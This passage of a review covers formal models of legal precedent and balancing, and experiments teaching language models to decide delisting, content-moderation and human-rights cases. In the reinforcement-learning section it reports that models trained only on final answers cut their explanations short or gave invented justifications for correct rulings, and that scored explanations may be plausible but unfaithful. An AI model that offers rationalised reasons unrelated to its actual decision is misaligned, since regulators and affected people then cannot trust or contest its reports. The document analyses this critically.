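Canavotto examines a fix that Horty had suggested, under which a new decision must not add any contradiction to those already present in past decisions. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) illustrates this rule with a tax dispute. Two people who had gone abroad to work wanted to move their tax residence there. Each had been away for only a month but had a permanent job abroad. The first lost because a month was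 too short. The second, who had also opened a foreign bank account, won because of the job. The first ruling therefore ranks the short stay above the job, and the second does the reverse.

A third person has also spent a month abroad and has a permanent job there, but still owns a house at home. The first ruling put a short stay above a job, so a short stay and a house together must also outrank a job, which favors the home country. The second ruling put a job above a short stay alone. A decision for the taxpayer would therefore create a new contradiction, while a decision for the home country would not. The court must find for the home country even though its precedents conflict.

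Canavotto proves that this rule always allows a decision for at least one side, so a court never faces contradictory duties. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons soon becomes unmanageable as the number of factors grows, but Canavotto's shortcut for the check needs at most two comparisons per precedent, or 600 for 300 precedents.

An example in Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, shows that the rule does not resolve every conflict. In one case, a company that had protected its trade secret won, although outsiders could work out the secret from the product and the company had disclosed it to some of them. In another, a company with a stronger case lost. It had also protected its secret, the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, and the only factor in the defendant's favor was that outsiders could work out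 the secret from the product. A new dispute has all four factors. Under the result model, the first ruling requires a win for the company and the second requires a win for the defendant. Canavotto's rule would allow either outcome, because each ranking already appears in a past decision.

Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by looking at who decided the cases and when. They set aside decisions from courts that have no authority over the present one, and decisions that a court with the power to overrule them has since overruled. If the remaining precedents still conflict, they favour the more recent decision of the higher court. *When Precedents Clash* (2024), by the same researchers, also excludes decisions made in ignorance of a binding precedent. This approach would work well for a regulator whose decisions go on appeal to a court. It is less useful when two officials of equal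 rank contradict each other in the same month, because neither can overrule the other and the dates hardly matter.

Morello and colleagues instead estimate each precedent's reliability. They count how often the cases it should govern came out the way it requires, and give more weight to precedents with a better record. This method needs no hierarchy of courts, but it favours whatever most officials do. A careful and correct ruling would count for little if most officials ignored it.

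### Balancing by formula

*Towards a simple mathematical model for the legal concept of balancing* (Zufall, Kimura and Peng, 2022) weighs privacy against access to information with a formula that has three variables. The person's public status, p, is 0.01 for someone unknown to the public, 0.5 for the mayor of Paris and 0.95 for the US president. The sphere of the information, s, is 0.05 for health data, 0.75 for professional misconduct and 0.95 for a major crime. The time, t, is the number of years since the events. The formula gives a score, u, normally between 0 and 1. Access prevails if u is above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 for their test. Otherwise, privacy prevails.

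The training data did not come from actual rulings. A qualified German lawyer, guided by case law, gave a score to each of 150 combinations of five statuses, five spheres and six ages of information, from new to ten years old. The researchers then fitted a curve to those scores by least squares, which minimises the squared errors. With rounded coefficients, the result is:

u = (0.530s − 0.011p + 0.242p² + 0.296ps − 0.056s²) / (1 − 0.212L + 0.166L²), where L = ln(t + 1)

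The top line measures the public's interest in the information when it is new, and the bottom line adjusts it for the passage of time.

Zufall and colleagues tested the formula on one real case. The former managing director of a large regional association in Germany wanted search results about its financial trouble removed. The association had run a deficit of nearly a million euros, and the reports also mentioned that he had called in sick shortly before. Germany's Federal Supreme Court refused his request. The researchers set p at 0.6, s at 0.82 and t at 6. The numerator is 0.623 and the denominator is 1.215, so u is 0.513 and access prevails, as it did in court.

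But if his status were 0.55 instead of 0.6, u would fall to 0.492 and he would win, and it is hard to justify one figure over the other. The formula's usual error is also larger than the margin in this case. When the researchers predicted each of the lawyer's scores from the others, the average error was 0.073, nearly six times the distance between 0.513 and the threshold. Agreement with the court in one case this close is therefore weak evidence that the formula works.

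The formula also handles time oddly. For a major crime by a little-known person, the lawyer's score fell from 0.65 to 0.60 in the first year, as it should if the public's interest fades, but the formula's score rises from 0.54 to 0.57. Another problem is that the formula's denominator is the same for every kind of information. Over ten years, the lawyer's score for a US president's health data dropped from 0.40 to zero, while the score for the little-known person's crime fell only to 0.35, but the formula reduces both by 31%.

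The plumber from the earlier example has a status of 0.01 and a sphere of 0.75. This formula gives him a score of 0.37 on the day the local paper reports the fraud, so the search engine would have to drop the link immediately. The formula has no variable for whether he still takes deposits from customers, because Zufall and colleagues treat other criteria as irrelevant or fix them at a neutral 0.5.

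The formula has the advantage that anyone can find these faults with a calculator, which is not true of the faults in a large neural network. It also gives an answer in every case, whereas the precedent models leave many cases undecided. But its answers look equally precise whether or not past decisions support them.

### Factors with degrees

The factor "ten years old" is crude because it treats a report from nine years ago like one from last week. Morello and colleagues suspect that crude factors explain some of the contradictions in their police cases. For example, the factor "vehicle contents suggest drugs" covered both a strong smell of marijuana, which tended to appear in cases the prosecution won, and syringes, which tended to appear in cases it lost.

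The result model adapts easily if builders replace such factors with scales. Van Woerkom and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old with five previous offences who has been classed as likely to reoffend. A 24-year-old with ten must then be classed the same way, assuming that youth and a longer record both increase the risk. Similarly, if the regulator delisted a ten-year-old report, it would have to delist an otherwise identical twelve-year-old one, but could still refuse to delist a nine-year-old one.

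Scales cause more trouble for the reason model. In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), Horty reports that adding them made it equivalent to the result model, and proposes a change to keep the two distinct. The models become equivalent because any weaker value on a scale can serve as a new reason for the other side. For example, "only nine years old" is a reason for access that was not present in the precedent about a ten-year-old, so an official can always use it to distinguish the new case.

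The result model also assumes that a factor always favours the same side, whatever the other facts are. Van Woerkom and colleagues borrow a counterexample in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day might be a reason to go. In delisting, the age of a report usually favours privacy, but an old report about someone who has just become a candidate for office may show a pattern that voters want to know about. The formula by Zufall and colleagues uses degrees from the start, and it can represent some of these interactions because it multiplies status by sphere. But somebody still has to assign the managing director a 0.6, and in that case the choice determined the outcome.

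### Choosing the factors

The choice of factors can also determine the outcome under the precedent models. In the second delisting request, the conviction was not spent. This counted as the absence of a factor for delisting, but an official could equally code "conviction not spent" as a factor for access. The official could then distinguish the precedent, which contained no such factor, and the reason model would no longer require delisting.

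Neither coding is obviously wrong. Mullins accepts that being off its leash is a reason to keep an animal off a plane, but notes that the absence of a factor does not always help the other side. In a trade secrets case, bribing the company's employee counts against a defendant, but not having bribed anyone does not count in the defendant's favor. The regulator would need to decide for each factor whether its absence helps the other side, and keep its separate code for missing facts. Official delisting criteria narrow the choice of factors but leave much of the coding to officials.

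More detailed coding reduces the risk of treating different cases as alike, but each precedent then settles a smaller share of possible cases. With six factors a side, the precedent with three factors for the winner and two against forces the outcome in 0.8% of possible cases under the result model. With ten factors a side, it forces the outcome in 512 of 1,048,576 possible cases, or 0.05%. This share halves with each further factor added to both sides.

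A regulator can measure how much its coding choices matter by having two officials separately code the same rulings and new requests, then comparing which outcomes the precedents require under each version. Where the versions disagree, the outcome depends on the coding as much as on the precedents, so a model that departs from one version has not necessarily made a mistake.

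## Teaching a model from a small set of cases

A regulator wants a model that decides new requests as its experts would, including the many that past rulings don't settle. The regulator can write its criteria into the prompt, show the model past rulings, use the majority outcome among similar rulings, or train the model on the rulings. These methods differ in how many rulings they need, what they cost and how they tend to fail.

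| Method | How it works | Expert rulings needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The model applies criteria in the prompt to the facts | None, except for testing | Drafting the criteria | Vague wording leaves the model to supply its own weights |
| Fixed examples | Every prompt contains the same past rulings | About 4 to 100 | Longer prompts | The model becomes stricter or more lenient, but no better at telling cases apart |
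| Retrieved examples | Each prompt contains the rulings most similar to the new case | Enough to include close matches, usually hundreds | Longer prompts and a search program | Two cases look alike but differ on the fact that matters |
| Binding precedents that vote | The model picks the retrieved rulings that apply, and their most common outcome wins | Enough to include several close matches | One comparison for each retrieved ruling | Several poor rulings outvote a sound one |
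| Fine-tuning | Training makes the experts' answers more likely | About 200 or more | Training, and retraining when the criteria change | The model learns outdated criteria along with current ones |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts each case many times, and training favours the attempts that match the expert ruling | About 60 to 700 | Heavy computation | The stated reasons shrink or become rationalisations |

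### Rules and examples in the prompt

For the plumber's request, the regulator might instruct the model to consider the age of the report, the seriousness of the offence and whether he still works in the trade. Such instructions rarely give the weight of each factor. Examples can convey the weights indirectly, because the model can compare the plumber's request with others that succeeded or failed.

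Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared rules with examples on posts from the social network Bluesky. Their test set, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts in four equal groups: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the harmful ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, but no expert moderators took part, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of Bluesky's policy.

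The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe posts that the model flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. With the full written policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on the random posts, for an F1 of 0.60. Accuracy would mean little here, because only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe and a model that flagged nothing would be right 97% of the time.

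The written policy contained definitions of each label, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers used those of Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. With the definitions alone, the models flagged far too many posts. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky's own moderation had an F1 of only 0.22 on the random posts, because it missed 88% of the unsafe ones.

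The researchers then replaced the detailed policy with ten past Bluesky decisions for each label and ten safe posts as examples. Gemini 3.5 again did best, with an F1 of 0.59. Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so one extra false alarm could explain the difference from 0.60. GPT-5.6's F1 barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.42, but its recall rose from 0.58 to 0.88 while its precision fell from 0.31 to 0.27. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, also caught more unsafe posts and raised more false alarms, and its F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

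Most models did best with typical examples, meaning the posts closest to the average for each label. They did much worse with the examples most similar to the post under review, which led them to flag harmless posts, often as rude. This is probably because the similar examples were all posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful. With nine labels, the model would see about 90 harmful posts resembling the new one and only ten safe posts. A regulator would have the same problem if the only examples it showed the model were refused requests similar to the plumber's.

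Examples also multiplied the cost of running Gemini 3.5 by 2.7 and GPT-5.6 by 32, and made Gemma 4 run about 6.5 times slower. Much of the extra processing came from images in the example posts, so using short written rulings as examples should be cheaper.

Majumdar and colleagues also examined why models disagree. When both had the full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, another downloadable model, usually chose the same label for posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful. Their agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance. With typical examples instead of rules, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 reached 0.82.

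The researchers asked the models to cite the parts of the policy that supported each decision. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each ignored about half of the 177 rules. When the two models chose the same label, they cited the rules with similar frequency (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For example, if Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions.

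Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and often disagreed about which model was right, with a kappa of only 0.27. A regulator could still use the citations to find the criterion that needs clearer wording. The citations are weaker evidence of how a model reached its decision, since a plausible citation may not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

### Letting precedents vote

A retrieved ruling can also help determine the outcome directly. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested a procedure in which the rulings in similar past cases count as votes. The work first appeared in 2023 and used a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

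The procedure has three steps:

1. Retrieve. A program converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. Select. The language model compares the new case with each of the 15 separately. It receives both texts and the earlier decision, and answers whether the earlier case is relevant.
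3. Decide. A program adopts the most common outcome among the relevant cases. The closest case breaks a tie, and it also decides the outcome if the model finds none of the 15 relevant.

Suppose the model finds five rulings relevant to the plumber's request, and three of them went against the applicant. The plumber loses, even if the model would have ruled for him on its own.

Chen and Zhang tested this on five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed a comment. The other two groups had rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. Both had seen toxic posts before, and the members of one had also been targets of them.

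Voting was far more accurate than giving the same model the written guidelines. The gain was 32.9 percentage points in r/Games, 23.9 in r/Coronavirus, and 23.6 and 20.8 in the two rating groups. In r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gain of 10.6 points was not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that moderators there tolerate more doubtful comments, so precedents may have less to clarify.

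They also ran the procedure with 95 people in place of the model. Some participants worked from the written rules. Others read the 15 retrieved cases, marked the relevant ones and then gave their own decision, which did not have to follow the precedents. The researchers could therefore compare each person's decision with the vote of the cases that person had marked.

In the four groups where voting had helped the model, voting also beat people working from rules, by 16.0 to 23.3 points. But when people saw the precedents and decided for themselves, they did not do significantly better than people with rules in any of these groups. In r/AmItheAsshole, people who had read the precedents did 20 points better than those with rules, but voting brought no significant gain.

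This is reasonable evidence that precedents help people more when they are binding, but the experiment was small. Participants judged only ten comments from r/Coronavirus and 20 from r/Games. The scoring also favours conformity, because the correct answer was whatever the moderators had done, so someone who rightly departed from a bad precedent would lose marks. The experiment also doesn't show that language models need binding precedents. Chen and Zhang could not fit all 15 cases into one prompt, so they never tested the model with non-binding precedents.

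Accuracy stopped improving at three retrieved cases in one group and five in another, but was still rising at ten in r/Games. Retrieving very few cases gave unpredictable results, partly because all of them could have the wrong outcome. Voting therefore needs a good supply of close matches. The similar system in *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 40,000 stored cases, while the regulator has 300 rulings.

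Under the result model, a single ruling can force the outcome, but in a vote, several loosely similar rulings can outweigh that ruling. A regulator could avoid this by first checking whether any ruling forces the outcome and holding a vote only if none does.

### Adding precedents to the rules

Regulators can use rules and cases together. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) measured what precedents add when a model already has the complete rules. It tested two "System One" models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. Each model decided every case twice, once with the rules alone and once with the rules and the five most similar past decisions.

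In one benchmark, HateModerate, the model has to identify which of Facebook's 41 hate speech policies a sentence violates, if any. In the other, PluRule, it has to identify which of a Reddit community's rules a comment breaks, if any. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose exactly the right answer.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, with precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, with precedents |
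|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateModerate | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| PluRule, six large communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |

Precedents raised Jev's score in all three comparisons, by 22.2, 12.4 and 5.2 points, but made little difference to Laya's on PluRule. The scores are still modest. Half of the PluRule comments broke no rule, so always answering "no rule broken" would score 50%. Jev scored less than four points above that on the test set.

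In another test, Mazzoni and Failla removed the written rules from HateModerate and replaced the policy names in the precedents with arbitrary codes. Jev still chose correctly 52.5% of the time, although it also had fewer options. This suggests that the precedents helped by letting Jev match a sentence to similar old ones, even without knowing what the policies were. Relying on similarity would be risky in delisting, where a request from a plumber who has become a bus driver may look almost identical to one from a plumber who is still taking deposits.

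Precedents can also raise a score without improving a model's judgment. On HateXplain, a collection of offensive and ordinary posts, five labelled examples raised Laya's F1 from 57.3% to 59.3%. But its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3%, and its ability to rank offensive posts above ordinary ones fell almost to chance. Laya had called many more posts offensive. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgments about human rights, similarly reports that four examples mainly changed how strictly models judged. A regulator should therefore check precision and recall separately whenever it adds examples.

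### Why the results seem to conflict

Cases beat rules easily in Chen and Zhang's experiment but only matched them on ModerationBench. This may be partly because ModerationBench used better rules, which left less for cases to add. Chen and Zhang used public community guidelines and the instructions given to toxicity raters, while the Bluesky policy ran to about 3,000 words and included exceptions. A newer model may also get more out of a long policy than GPT-4 Turbo could.

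The tests also differed in whether the same people supplied the examples and the correct answers. In the Reddit tests, the communities' own moderators supplied both. On ModerationBench, the examples were Bluesky's decisions, but the researchers supplied the correct answers. They considered 16% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful to be safe, so a model that learned to reproduce Bluesky's decisions perfectly would lose marks.

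Mazzoni and Failla reran ModerationBench with text descriptions in place of the images, and this time the most similar examples raised Jev's F1 from 73.2% to 79.1%. Their examples included safe posts as well as unsafe ones, and carried the researchers' labels instead of Bluesky's. However, Jev had no written policy in either condition, so the result does not show that similar cases would improve on detailed rules.

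Whether precedents are binding also matters, at least for people. Only Chen and Zhang let precedents determine the outcome, while in the other two studies the model could disregard them.

Some of the variation comes from the models, since Jev and Laya reacted differently to the same precedents. Studies of other legal tasks also disagree about whether examples help. In *LAMUS* (2026), which sorted sentences from American judgments by their role in the argument, examples reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 12% to 17%. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) found that examples were the most consistently effective way to prompt small models.

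None of these experiments required a model to weigh two rights. Bluesky's rules spell out many exceptions, so a careful reader can often look up the answer. Delisting criteria list factors without giving their weights, so examples may well add more there, but this is an untested guess.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred rulings

Fine-tuning can teach a model distinctions that experts find hard to put into words. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on how many examples this takes. Experts compared 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives and judged whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one, or concerned a different policy. The task requires expert judgment, although it does not involve balancing rights.

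The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They tested the model on pairs it had not seen in training. Its agreement with the expert labels, measured by kappa, rose from 0.20 before training to 0.32 with 50 training pairs, 0.36 with 100, 0.42 with 200, 0.46 with 400 and 0.52 with about 800. After the first 50 pairs, each doubling of the training set added roughly 0.05. If delisting followed the same curve, a regulator with 240 training rulings would need another 240 to raise kappa by the next 0.05.

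Prompting was much less effective. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-5 reached 0.28, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly lower. All three models are from 2025, so current models may do better.

Two experts who independently labelled some of the pairs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53, and Chang and colleagues conclude that their model reached the human level. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the model learned from labels that followed an early, lenient instruction about when two directives concern the same policy, while the two experts used a stricter one. On that question, each expert matched the original labels only about 44% of the time, so the model had learned to reproduce judgments that experts would no longer make. Before fine-tuning, a regulator should check that its old rulings follow its current criteria.

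Other recent work uses similar numbers of examples. *JudgePanel* (2026) proposes using 200 to 500 human-labelled samples to adapt a judge model, which evaluates other models' answers, to a new subject. In *LAMUS*, fine-tuning improved accuracy more than any prompting method did.

But a fine-tuned model can be hard to redirect. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned to apply its own list of safety categories. Its F1 on the random Bluesky posts was 0.14, and giving it Bluesky's policy raised that only to 0.24. Llama 4, the general model it came from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. If the law on old convictions changes, adding a paragraph to the prompt may not be enough to correct a model trained on the old law.

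### Reinforcement learning against expert rulings

In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a given answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to the same case, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to three moderation tasks at Meta.

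Their method, called GRPO, compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same case:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model answers the plumber's request eight times, and two of the answers match the official's ruling. If a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two matching answers each get an advantage of 1.73, so training makes them more likely. The other six get −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight answers match, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

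Liu and colleagues used 661 expert-labelled examples for one task and 200 for another. The resulting models often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples. Using fewer labels saves a lot of time, because expert labels are slow to produce even at Meta. Policy staff there label the first few hundred examples, and reviewers then train for about two months before producing a few hundred labels a week.

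The researchers reduced the number further by having a model answer each of 677 training cases six times and keeping only the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 and 0.79 for cases the model got right every time. Finding the variable cases does not require expert labels, so a regulator could run a model on undecided requests and ask its experts to rule on the ones where the answer changes. The regulator would still need rulings on ordinary requests for testing.

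Saving expert time this way requires more computation. On one task, Liu and colleagues set the model's threshold so that 90% of its flags were correct. Raising the number of samples in each training step from 128 to 1,024 increased the share of violations the model caught from 18% to 81%.

The effect on the model's explanations is a more serious problem for a regulator. When the score depended only on the final answer, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, often to little more than "true" or "false". Fine-tuning the model first prevented this, but the model then made more false statements in support of the right answer. A correct ruling with an invented justification would be of limited use in a dispute over rights.

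Liu and colleagues partly fixed this by also scoring the format, length and quality of the explanation. Another language model or a person judged the quality by checking the reasoning against a list of criteria. For one model, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61, although the margins of error overlap. But this scoring rewards plausible explanations, which may not be faithful.

Reinforcement learning does not always beat ordinary fine-tuning. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did worse when Chang and colleagues tried it on the Chinese directives. The reason is unclear because the studies differ in their tasks, scoring and computation.

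### Which method to try first

A regulator with 300 rulings should first decide how to compare the methods. If it tests six on the same held-out cases and reports the best score, some of that score will be luck. It could use the oldest 180 rulings for examples and training, the next 60 to choose a method, and the newest 60 only once, for the final test. A score of 80% on 60 cases has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the regulator should not choose a method based on small differences.

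The regulator should start with written criteria that include detailed guidance and exceptions. These require no training cases, and officials can correct them in an afternoon. The regulator can then add a few typical rulings, some for each side, and check whether the model has become better at judging which requests to grant or only more willing to grant them.

If the model still misjudges requests that resemble earlier ones, the regulator should try retrieval next. It should start with five to 15 rulings, include similar requests that had the opposite outcome, and exclude rulings that no longer reflect its criteria. It can also run a vote on the same rulings with little extra work. Where precedent is binding, or where treating like cases alike matters more than finding the best answer in each, the regulator could use the result of the vote. Elsewhere, if the vote and the model's own answer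 conflict, the regulator has good reason to send the request to an official.

Fine-tuning makes sense once the regulator has about 200 suitable rulings and its criteria are stable. The regulator should train the model on 45 rulings, then 90, then 180, and compare the scores. If the score has stopped rising, collecting more rulings of the same kind will probably not help. Reinforcement learning should come last, because it needs the most computing and engineering and can worsen the reasons the model gives. An organisation with very few rulings but plenty of computing power might try it before fine-tuning. With either method, training should stop once the model agrees with the officials as often as they agree with each other.

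## Testing decisions against human rights judgments the model has not seen

Two studies from 2026 came closer to testing rights balancing than the moderation experiments did. They had language models predict recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. One study reported accuracy of up to 96%. In the other, a newer model did about as well as a program that always gives the same answer.

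### Why researchers use Strasbourg judgments

The European Court of Human Rights provides the closest public test of whether a model has learned to balance competing rights. Its judges weigh a right against a competing interest, such as a demonstrator's freedom of assembly against the flow of traffic, and they publish the facts, the outcome and their reasons. Judgments are dated, so researchers can pick ones issued after a model's training ended. The court's staff also summarise the facts of a case before the judges decide it, so a test can use these summaries to avoid revealing the outcome to the model.

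The court's cases only partly match one like the plumber's. Complaints are always against a state, so the competing interest is often public order rather than another person's right. Because of the margin of appreciation, a model could also weigh a case sensibly and still mispredict the result by deferring too little to the state. And a model can score well by repeating past outcomes. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a law blog, warns that algorithms tend to reproduce earlier outcomes, whereas the court treats the Convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning develops.

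Researchers have tested programs on human rights judgments for a decade. According to Zambrano, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy in 2016 on 584 cases, half of which involved violations. Critics then got lower scores with similar methods on larger sets, and a 2019 study of 11,000 cases reached 82% with neural networks. Those programs gave no reasons that a lawyer could assess, but current language models can write a full judgment.

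### Thirteen freedom-of-assembly cases

In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether legal material helps models predict the court's decisions. They used 13 cases on freedom of assembly and seven models, counting GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort as two. Each model received the court's short summary of the facts and had to answer "violation" or "no violation" and write a judgment. In one sample summary, Turkish police used water cannon on a demonstration near the Iraqi border and a demonstrator's hip was broken.

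The researchers supplied the law in six ways:

1. No added material. The model relied on what it had learned in training.
2. An outline of the legal test. The prompt set out the questions the court asks, in order.
3. Passages from the court's guide. A search program retrieved up to 20 extracts from the court's own guide to its freedom-of-assembly rulings.
4. A map of the law. The researchers turned the guide into a network that linked each part of the legal test to rulings, questions and example facts. A model chose a few starting points for each case, and a program collected the material linked to them.
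5. Passages and map side by side.
6. Passages and map, organised. GPT-5 combined them into a plan for the case, listing the questions to answer, the relevant precedents and the importance of each. Its instructions prohibited any prediction of the outcome. The model under test then decided the case.

The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes. Only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o finished training before the court decided the 13 cases. Engel and colleagues put the two models' cutoffs at July and October 2023.

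| Added material | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Average of the five later models | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 77 | 74 | 73 |
| Outline of the test | 77 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Passages | 100 | 100 | 72 | 80 |
| Map | 87 | 92 | 86 | 87 |
| Passages and map | 100 | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Passages and map, organised | 85 | 100 | 97 | 96 |

The averages for all seven models rise steadily from 73% to 96%, but the two older models, which could not have seen the judgments in training, did best with the passages alone. Both got every case right that way, and the organised plan reduced DeepSeek-R1's score to 85%. The later models gained nothing from the passages on average, and GPT-5 at high effort fell from 85% to 54% with them. The plan produced the 96% average, but the researchers added it late and it was not in their registered design.

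The bare outline raised average accuracy by only two points, which is within the margin of error. It lists the questions without showing how the court tends to answer them. The guide shows this in separate sections on the narrow latitude states get when they ban assemblies outright or restrict them because of their message, and on the wider latitude they get when they punish disruption. A regulator could test the same idea by adding short summaries of how its officials have weighed each factor.

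### Whether the material revealed the outcomes

The scores mean little if the added material contained the answers. The guide is the most likely source of a leak, because the researchers used a 2025 edition and the European Court of Human Rights regularly adds new rulings to it. The court's *Article 11* page lists rulings chosen for updating the guide, and some date from late 2024 and January 2025, long after both older models' cutoffs. Engel and colleagues do not list their 13 cases, so readers cannot check whether the guide discusses any of them.

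The results provide some evidence against a leak. If the passages had plainly stated the outcomes, every model should have benefited, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got only 46% to 62% of cases right when given them. A better check would be to repeat the test with the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 11 of the Convention* (2023). The court last updated that edition in August 2023, before it decided any of the 13 cases.

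The map could also have leaked outcomes, because a model added summaries of the cited rulings based on its training. The organised plan carried a similar risk, because GPT-5's training ran to September 2024 and may have included some of the 13 judgments. Even with predictions banned, GPT-5 could have chosen precedents that favoured the side it recalled as the winner. However, GPT-5 got only 77% to 85% of the cases right without added material, so it did not reliably recall the outcomes. GPT-4o also reached 100% with the passages alone, so its score does not depend on GPT-5 leaking the outcomes.

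Engel and colleagues argue that if the models had simply remembered the judgments, adding material would have made no difference. This is a reasonable reply to the concern about memorization, but it does not rule out that the added material contained the answers, which would also explain the improvement they observed.

The paper also does not report how many of the 13 cases were violations, so it gives no majority baseline. A program that always answered "violation" would score 77% if ten were violations, the same as GPT-4o without added material, and 100% if all 13 were. The 73% average without added material is therefore weak evidence that the models understood the law.

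### What 13 correct answers can show

Even without a leak, a model could get all 13 cases right partly by luck. If it is right with probability p on each case, independently, it gets them all right with probability p¹³. For p = 0.75, this is 0.024, or about one time in 42. The usual 95% interval excludes only values of p that would make a perfect score less than 2.5% likely, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 75% (0.025^(1/13) = 0.753).

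GPT-4o's improvement is also uncertain. It got ten of the 13 cases right without the passages (an interval of 46% to 95%) and all 13 with them. If the passages made no real difference and each of the three changed answers was equally likely to go in either direction, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

The paper's statistical tables contain 4,914 observations, but these come from running and grading the same 13 cases many times. When Engel and colleagues allow for this, the organised plan's average gain is 23 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.3 and an interval of about 10 to 35 points. Even this interval may be too narrow, because their method tends to understate uncertainty with so few cases. The plan probably improved the average score on cases like these, but the tests do not show whether better legal reasoning or leaked information was responsible.

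### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, examined the reasoning more closely. They collected 30 freedom-of-expression cases published from April 2025 onwards and evaluated GPT-5.4 on 22 of them. For each case, the model received the facts and national law as set out in the judgment (about 5,000 words on average) and the application numbers of the precedents the court had cited. It then wrote an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predicted whether there had been a violation.

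The researchers compared three prompts. The first described the task but not the legal test. The second included an expert's instructions for four steps: deciding whether there was an interference, then answering the three questions of the proportionality test. For the third, GPT-5.4 first read the court's guide and drew up its own method. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the model's assessments with the court's and rated how thoroughly the model had carried out each step.

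| Prompt | Correct outcomes | Students' rating, out of 5 | AI graders' rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 82% | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert's steps | 77% | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Method drawn from the guide | 77% | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Always "violation" | 77% | – | – |

The expert's steps raised the reasoning score by half a point but did not make the predictions more accurate. The court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" scored 77%. Two of the prompts also scored 77%, and the third got one more case right.

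The last of the expert's steps, as printed in the paper, has the answers reversed. Under it, the model should predict a violation if the interference was necessary, and no violation if it was not. If GPT-5.4 received this version, the mistake may have lowered its accuracy. The method drawn from the guide had the same accuracy without this mistake, so the mistake is unlikely to explain the whole result.

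Contamination is a smaller concern here because it would normally raise the score. GPT-5.4's training ran to the end of August 2025, so it could have included about half the cases. The model also received the court's own choice of precedents and an account of the facts written after the decision. It still did no better than the baseline in two of the three conditions.

In 60 rated assessments, the quality of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct. The correlation was 0.08, and the average rating was 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones. With so few assessments, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a modest link remains possible. But a regulator should not treat a thorough assessment as a sign that the decision is correct.

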